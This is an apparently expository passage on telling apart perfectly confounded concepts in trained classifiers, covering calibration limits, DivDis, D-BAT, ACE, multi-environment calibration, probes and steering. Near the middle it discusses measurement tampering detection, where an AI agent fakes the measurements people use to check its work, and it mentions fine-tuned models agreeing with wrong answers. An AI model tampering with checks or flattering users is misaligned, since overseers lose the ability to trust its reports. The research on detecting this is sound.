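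The researchers repeated the selection with a separate reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, but this did not solve the problem either. Agreement with wrong answers decreased in 2 of 20 runs, and reliance on the ambiance rule decreased in 8 of 20. The reward model had not been trained on the confounded examples, so the result is evidence about using it as a filter, not about which concept a reward model learns from confounded data.

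These experiments measured behaviour and confidence but not calibration on the fine-tuning data. They are evidence that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it learned the intended rule. This finding is related to the argument about calibration but does not test it.

### What experiments can add to the proof

The premises imply that matched classifiers get equal scores, so no experiment is needed to show this. Experiments are useful for finding out how often perfect confounding occurs and which concept a network learns when it does, since the proof leaves both questions open.

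The experiments above give little evidence of how often perfect confounding occurs. The news stories and sentence pairs were only imperfectly confounded, and the restaurant reviews became perfectly confounded because the researchers filtered them. The filter left 4,038 reviews, about as many as the 4,279 counterexamples in the test set. If those counterexamples are the reviews that the filter removed, ambiance and opinion agreed in only about half of the original collection. To estimate how common perfect confounding is in practice, researchers would have to count the cross-type inputs in datasets as developers use them, and they could do this only for rival concepts that someone had thought of.

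Which concept a model follows varies with the task. Models followed the rival rule in 40% of the cross-type reviews and 78% of the arithmetic tests. The rival rule's influence also depends on the strength of the correlation. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) varied the share of Waterbirds training images in which background and bird matched. When that share rose from 50% to 90%, a standard detector went from failing to flag 60% of birdless landscapes as unfamiliar to failing to flag 74%.

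Rates like these can serve as prior odds for a new network with similar training data. Someone who fine-tunes a model on conversations in which the user is always right has good reason to suspect that it will also agree with wrong answers, and a low ECE on those conversations is no reason to drop the suspicion. But the rates cannot show which concept a particular network learned. The 100 BERT models had the same design and fine-tuning data, but their reliance on shortcuts varied with the random seed. The researchers who trained them therefore advise applying a stress-test result only to the individual trained model, not to its design or training method.

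## What can tell the two concepts apart

Evidence can distinguish an expression reader from a matched text reader only if it breaks one of the three premises. The earlier comparison of a classifier's confidence on clear and faint words broke premise 2. Most other methods break premise 3 by using inputs from outside the training distribution or by looking inside the network. Collecting labelled data from several places breaks premise 1 if the two concepts disagree in some of them.

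### A single cross-type picture

If a classifier must use either the facial expression or the text, its answer for one smiling face with the word SAD on it shows which it uses. This test breaks premise 3, but it needs no label because it only checks what the classifier does.

A label for the same picture shows which concept the makers want. If annotators make mistakes 5% of the time and both concepts seemed equally likely beforehand, one label of "happy" makes the expression 19 times as likely as the word to be the intended concept. A second annotator who independently agrees raises this to 19² = 361. The calculation fails if the annotators' mistakes have a common cause, such as an instruction they both misread.

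More candidate rules require more pictures. A classifier that answers "happy" when either the face or the word is happy agrees with the expression reader on a smiling face with SAD. An unsmiling face with HAPPY separates the two. Telling 1,000 candidate rules apart takes at least ten pictures, because each two-way answer can at best halve the number of rules that remain (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

Trained networks often follow neither rule consistently. The language models that Africa and Mani fine-tuned on restaurant reviews followed the ambiance rule in about 40% of the test reviews, so testing them on a single review would have been misleading. Testing a model on 100 randomly chosen cross-type reviews would estimate such a rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

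The main difficulty is that someone has to think of the rival concept first. The input may also be hard to make. Writing SAD on a photograph is easy, but an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung without a chest drain has to come from a suitable patient or a convincing simulation. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* proposes making such images with diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. At certain stages of training, these models can produce new combinations of features even though the features were correlated in their training data. But an artificial image may contain traces of how it was made, and a network could respond to those instead of to the concept.

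### How DivDis uses unlabelled pictures

Developers often have many unlabelled inputs from the setting where they plan to use a classifier. If some of these are cross-type, DivDis can use them without anyone first identifying which ones. Lee and colleagues call the confounded labelled data the source data and the unlabelled inputs the target data. Their method has four steps:

1. Build a network with one shared part that extracts features and several output layers, called heads. Each head acts as a separate classifier.
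2. Train every head to predict the labels of the source data.
3. During the same training, penalise the heads if their predictions on the target data are statistically dependent.
4. Obtain labels for the few target inputs on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

The penalty in step 3 is the mutual information between two heads' predictions,

Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

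where p(a, b) is the share of target inputs to which one head gives label a and the other gives label b, and the sum runs over all pairs of labels. It is zero when knowing one head's prediction is no help in guessing the other's.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not work as well. One head could then give the opposite of the other's answer on every target input, and both would still depend on the same feature. Requiring independence rules this out, because each head's answer would be perfectly predictable from the other's. A head could still be independent if it gave every target input the same label, so Lee and colleagues add an optional penalty that keeps the proportion of each label in a head's predictions close to an expected value.

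DivDis was tested on the perfectly confounded Waterbirds-CC, using unlabelled data that contained all four combinations of bird and background. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations. Each result uses two heads or two networks.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ensemble trained to have dissimilar gradients | 33.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with the better network chosen by labels | 36.0% |
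| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between the two members of an ordinary ensemble helped little, presumably because both had learned to use the background. The labels in step 4 are useful only if one of the heads has learned the intended concept.

In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the source data, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, and the vehicle was the intended concept. On target data without this link, three existing methods did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, while DivDis was right more than 75% of the time. One label was enough to choose the better of DivDis's two heads when it was for an image on which they disagreed. A randomly chosen image is less useful, because both heads may give it the same label.

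DivDis trains new classifiers, so it doesn't directly show what an existing one has learned. To find out, an engineer could run the existing classifier on the target inputs where the heads disagree and check which head it matches.

### The share of cross-type pictures

The penalty in DivDis works best when the target data have a mix rate of 0.5. Suppose half the target faces smile and half the words are HAPPY. At a mix rate of m, the mutual information between expression and word is 1 − H(m) bits, where H is the entropy function used earlier for ensembles. This is 0 at m = 0.5, so one head can learn the expression and the other the word without any penalty. At m = 0.1 it is 0.53 bits, and the penalty pushes the heads away from that solution. At m = 0 it is 1 bit, as high as for two identical heads.

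Daniels and colleagues prove more generally that the correct pair of concepts minimises DivDis's penalty only if the two concepts are statistically independent on the target data. By their figures, this condition holds for the target data of Waterbirds-CC, where the mix rate is 0.5. D-BAT, the method from *Agree to Disagree*, instead trains the heads to disagree on every target input, which is correct only if every target input is cross-type.

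*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* varied the share of unlabelled digit and vehicle images on which the two concepts disagreed. DivDis did best when they disagreed on half of the images, and D-BAT when they disagreed on all of them. Away from these points, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. It approached chance as the share approached zero, because at zero the concepts are perfectly confounded in the target data too.

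Aligned AI's 2022 HappyFaces benchmark tests whether a method can separate two confounded concepts. The method receives labelled pictures of faces in which the expression always matches the word written on the picture, and unlabelled pictures in which the two disagree at a known rate. It has to produce one classifier for the expression and one for the word. The test set contains equal numbers of all four combinations of expression and word. If both classifiers relied on the word, they would get 100% on the word and 50% on the expression, so a method has to average above 75% to show that it has separated the concepts.

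The benchmark's two goals are to get both classifiers above 90% accuracy at the lowest possible mix rate and to achieve a high average score over mix rates from 0% to 30%. The best results at release were a score of 0.925 at a 10% mix rate and an average of 0.903. Armstrong's later work with Daniels and colleagues covers six other datasets but not HappyFaces, so it does not update these scores.

That later work introduced ACE, which needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. If an engineer sets the bound at 10%, ACE selects the 10% of target inputs that the heads are already most likely to label differently, and trains the heads to disagree confidently only on those. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of concepts minimises this training penalty as long as the bound for each kind of cross-type input does not exceed its true share. In their experiments, ACE did better than DivDis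 and D-BAT when the bound was correct and fairly close to the true mix rate.

Choosing the bound is still a problem. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising it until the loss on validation data gets noticeably worse, but they set the threshold for "noticeably" using the true mix rates and test results, which an engineer would not have.

### Diversity without the intended concept

Two heads can also disagree for reasons unrelated to either concept. A flexible network can fit the source data and still label the target inputs in any way, so many diverse sets of heads contain none that learned the intended concept.

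A small example shows how bad this can get. Take two smiling faces with SAD and two unsmiling faces with HAPPY, and write 1 for "happy". The expression reader's answers are 1100 and the text reader's are 0011. Now consider these eight lists of answers:

0000, 1111, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001, 0110.

Any two of the eight lists agree on at most two of the four pictures. If the expression is the intended concept, 1100 is the correct list, and the other seven each get at most half the pictures right, even though they form a very diverse set. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* proves more generally that for n target inputs, there can be 2n − 1 diverse heads, none of which does better than chance.

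DivDis succeeds when the network's design and earlier training make the intended concept easy to learn. In the same study's tests on Waterbirds-CC and on photographs of household and office objects, switching from the best network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding heads did not make up for the loss. With the second-best network for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, worst-group accuracy was 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five.

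Which network does best also depends on the unlabelled data. The researchers used D-BAT to train networks on the same labelled images with two different sets of unlabelled ones. With one set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and ResNet-18 only 56.7%. With the other, the simple network reached 55.4% and ResNet-18 77.0%.

Sometimes knowledge of how the concepts differ can replace the labels in step 4. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on measurement tampering detection, in which an AI agent may interfere with the measurements that people use to check its work. On trusted data the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" are perfectly confounded. On untrusted data, the agent sometimes makes a bad outcome look good but never the reverse. So when two heads disagree, the correct answer is always "bad", and the head that gives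 this answer follows the real outcome. On one of two datasets, ACE came within 1% of the best method at telling real successes from faked ones, without using any of the untrusted measurements.

### Calibration in several environments

Calibration can provide evidence about which concept a classifier learned if developers measure it separately in several environments, such as different hospitals. Wald and colleagues consider patients to whom a classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of being ill. In one hospital 85% of them are ill, and in another 95%. If the hospitals are the same size, the classifier is perfectly calibrated at 0.9 on the combined data. But the features that lead it to output 0.9 relate to illness differently in each hospital, so the classifier may be relying on something local, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

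A classifier is invariant if inputs that receive the same output have the same label frequency in every environment. Wald and colleagues prove a lemma that links this property to calibration:

- A classifier that is calibrated in every environment is invariant.
- For any invariant classifier f, there is a function g such that g(f(x)) is calibrated in every environment and has no higher mean squared error than f in any of them.

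In the worked example with the faces, one collection has no cross-type pictures and another has 10%. The expression reader is equally accurate in both, but the text reader's accuracy falls from 95% to 86%. No recalibration can make the text reader's confidence match its accuracy in both collections, because a single confidence cannot equal both 0.95 and 0.86.

Two environments may not be enough, because a classifier can combine a stable feature and an unstable one so that the differences cancel. Suppose that a classifier computes t = u + bv, where u is a symptom visible on an X-ray, v is the strength of a technician's mark, and b is the weight on the mark. Among ill patients and among healthy ones, u and v are independent and normally distributed. The symptom is 1 unit higher on average in ill patients and has a variance of 1 in every hospital. In hospital i, the mark is μᵢ units higher on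 average in ill patients and has a variance of σᵢ². If the illness is equally common everywhere and the averages lie symmetrically around zero, the log-odds of illness increase with t at the rate

(1 + bμᵢ) / (1 + b²σᵢ²).

To be calibrated in every hospital, the classifier needs this rate to be the same in all of them.

| Hospital | μᵢ | σᵢ² | Rate if b = 0 | Rate if b = 0.618 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
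| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.618 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.618 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.724 |

When b = 0, the classifier ignores the mark and the rate is always the same. When b = 0.618, it relies on the mark but can still be perfectly calibrated in hospitals A and B. Testing it in hospital C, where the mark carries no information, reveals this reliance.

Wald and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers and normally distributed features. If there are d unstable features, a classifier that is calibrated in more than 2d environments must give every unstable feature a weight of zero. The guarantee therefore needs at least three hospitals for one unstable feature and at least 201 for 100. The environments must also be in general position, which for a single feature means that no nonzero number x makes σᵢ²x + μᵢ the same in all of them. Almost every set of environments meets this condition.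 A second theorem covers predicting a continuous outcome from its causes and from unstable features, and the number of environments needed again grows with the number of features.

The method does not help if the two concepts agree in every environment, because the proof for matched classifiers then applies in each one, however many there are. In the example with the mark, if μᵢ and σᵢ² were the same everywhere, the rate would be the same for every value of b, and calibration would not rule out any classifier.

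The test can also reject the right classifier. If annotators mislabel 5% of the pictures in one collection and 10% in another, a classifier that reads expressions with a fixed confidence of 0.95 is miscalibrated in the second. Wald and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the environment affects the label only through the input's features. Their method also requires labelled data from every environment and a record of each example's source.

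### Heat maps

Looking inside a network violates premise 3 without requiring new inputs. On a training image of a digit and a vehicle, Lee and colleagues' two heads gave the same label, but one head's Grad-CAM heat map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Someone who knew the vehicle was the intended concept could have chosen the right head from this one image. A program could make the same comparison if the images came with outlines of the relevant objects.

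This worked well because the two concepts occupied separate halves of the image. In the face images, the word is written across the face, so a highlighted region might contain both letters and part of a smile. A heat map also shows which region a network used, but not which property of that region. For example, a network that distinguishes stars from moons by shape and one that distinguishes them by position could both highlight the star.

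### Probes and sparse features

Researchers also look for concepts in a network's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute for each input. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from these numbers. For example, a probe might take the activations for a picture of a face and predict whether the face is smiling.

A probe trained and tested on the labelled faces has the same problem as the original classifier, because smiles and the word HAPPY are perfectly confounded in its data too. It could detect either one with the same accuracy and calibration.

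Probes pick up correlated features even when the confounding is not perfect. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of ResNet-50. For each kind, they also collected 50 false positives, for example images without a horse that the horse probe had accepted. They then trained a second probe to separate these images from other images without a horse. None of the second probe's training images contained a horse, but it could still learn what tends to surround one.

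On average, the ordinary probes detected their objects with 81% accuracy on test sets where guessing would give 50%. The probes trained without examples of the object reached 74%. The two kinds also used similar directions in activation space, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means an identical direction. The ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy may therefore come from the object's surroundings.

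Heat maps for the probes supported this. The car probe often responded to wheels and road, and the building probe often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly because it was detecting sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the background had less effect on probes trained with outlines of the object. The outlines add information about which concept the researchers mean.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of two language models and measured how the probes' performance changed as two concepts became more correlated. They generated about 382,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. The probes worked consistently well up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. They note that no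 method can be expected to separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, although a few examples in which the concepts differ can be enough in theory.

They also tested sparse autoencoders, which convert a network's activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. One variant, which learns from the differences between pairs of inputs in which concepts change, kept roughly the same quality up to a correlation of 1. This result may not carry over to the faces, because any two labelled faces that differ in expression also differ in the word, so every difference contains both changes.

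Even a correct probe shows only that the network contains information about a concept. A network that classifies by the word may still represent the smile. To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers can change the feature's value inside the network and observe the effect, a method called steering.

Steering a feature associated with one concept often changes others too. Mueller and colleagues set the feature most closely associated with a concept to five times its highest normal value, then used a probe on the model's last layer to measure how much each concept had changed. With a standard sparse autoencoder on the smaller model, the effect on the intended concept was on average only 0.29 times the combined effect on the others, even though the training concepts had a correlation of just 0.1. Correlations had suggested that most of these features represented a single concept.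 So if an engineer steered a supposed "word" feature in a face classifier and the classifier's answer changed, the cause could be a change in how the network represented the smile.

### Accuracy without labels

Unlabelled cross-type pictures can show that two classifiers disagree, but not which one is right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. Even if we know the labelled training distribution exactly and how often every input occurs in the new setting, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there only if our assumptions determine the probability of each label for every new input.

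Suppose half of the new face pictures are cross-type. The text reader's accuracy is 0.50 if the labels follow the expression and 0.95 if they follow the word. The unlabelled pictures are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them alone can give the right accuracy in both.

Covariate shift and label shift, two common assumptions about how new data differ from training data, don't let us determine accuracy on cross-type pictures from the training distribution. Covariate shift assumes that each input keeps its label probabilities and only the frequencies of inputs change. This determines the accuracy if every new input lies in the support of the training distribution, but cross-type pictures lie outside it. Label shift assumes that only the proportions of the classes change, which rules out cross-type pictures because neither class contained any in training.

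Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method for estimating a classifier's accuracy in a new setting. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of training-distribution inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate there. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is then the predicted error rate in the new setting. Across a range of benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

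This method would fail on the text reader from the worked example. Every prediction has a confidence of 0.95, so either all predictions fall below a given threshold or none do. Having none below it comes closest to matching the 5% error rate, so the method would predict 100% accuracy on any collection of faces. The true accuracy is 50% if expression is the intended concept and half the pictures are cross-type.

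### Saying which concept was intended

Whether a classifier is wrong to use the word depends on what its makers wanted it to learn, which they have to specify directly or through labels. Even conclusive evidence that it uses the word doesn't show that doing so is a mistake.

Labels for cross-type pictures depend on the instructions annotators receive. Annotators told only to "mark the happy pictures" must decide for themselves how to label a smiling face with SAD written on it. If half of them go by the face and half by the word, their labels provide no basis for choosing between DivDis's two heads. The instruction "judge the expression and ignore any writing" specifies in advance that the face determines the label.

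A statement like this covers only the differences its author thought of. If the makers want to detect emotion and instruct annotators to judge the expression, the annotators can't work out from that instruction how to label a person smiling politely at a funeral. "Smiling" and "feeling happy" may also agree on every face in the training data, and the makers would have to say which one they meant.
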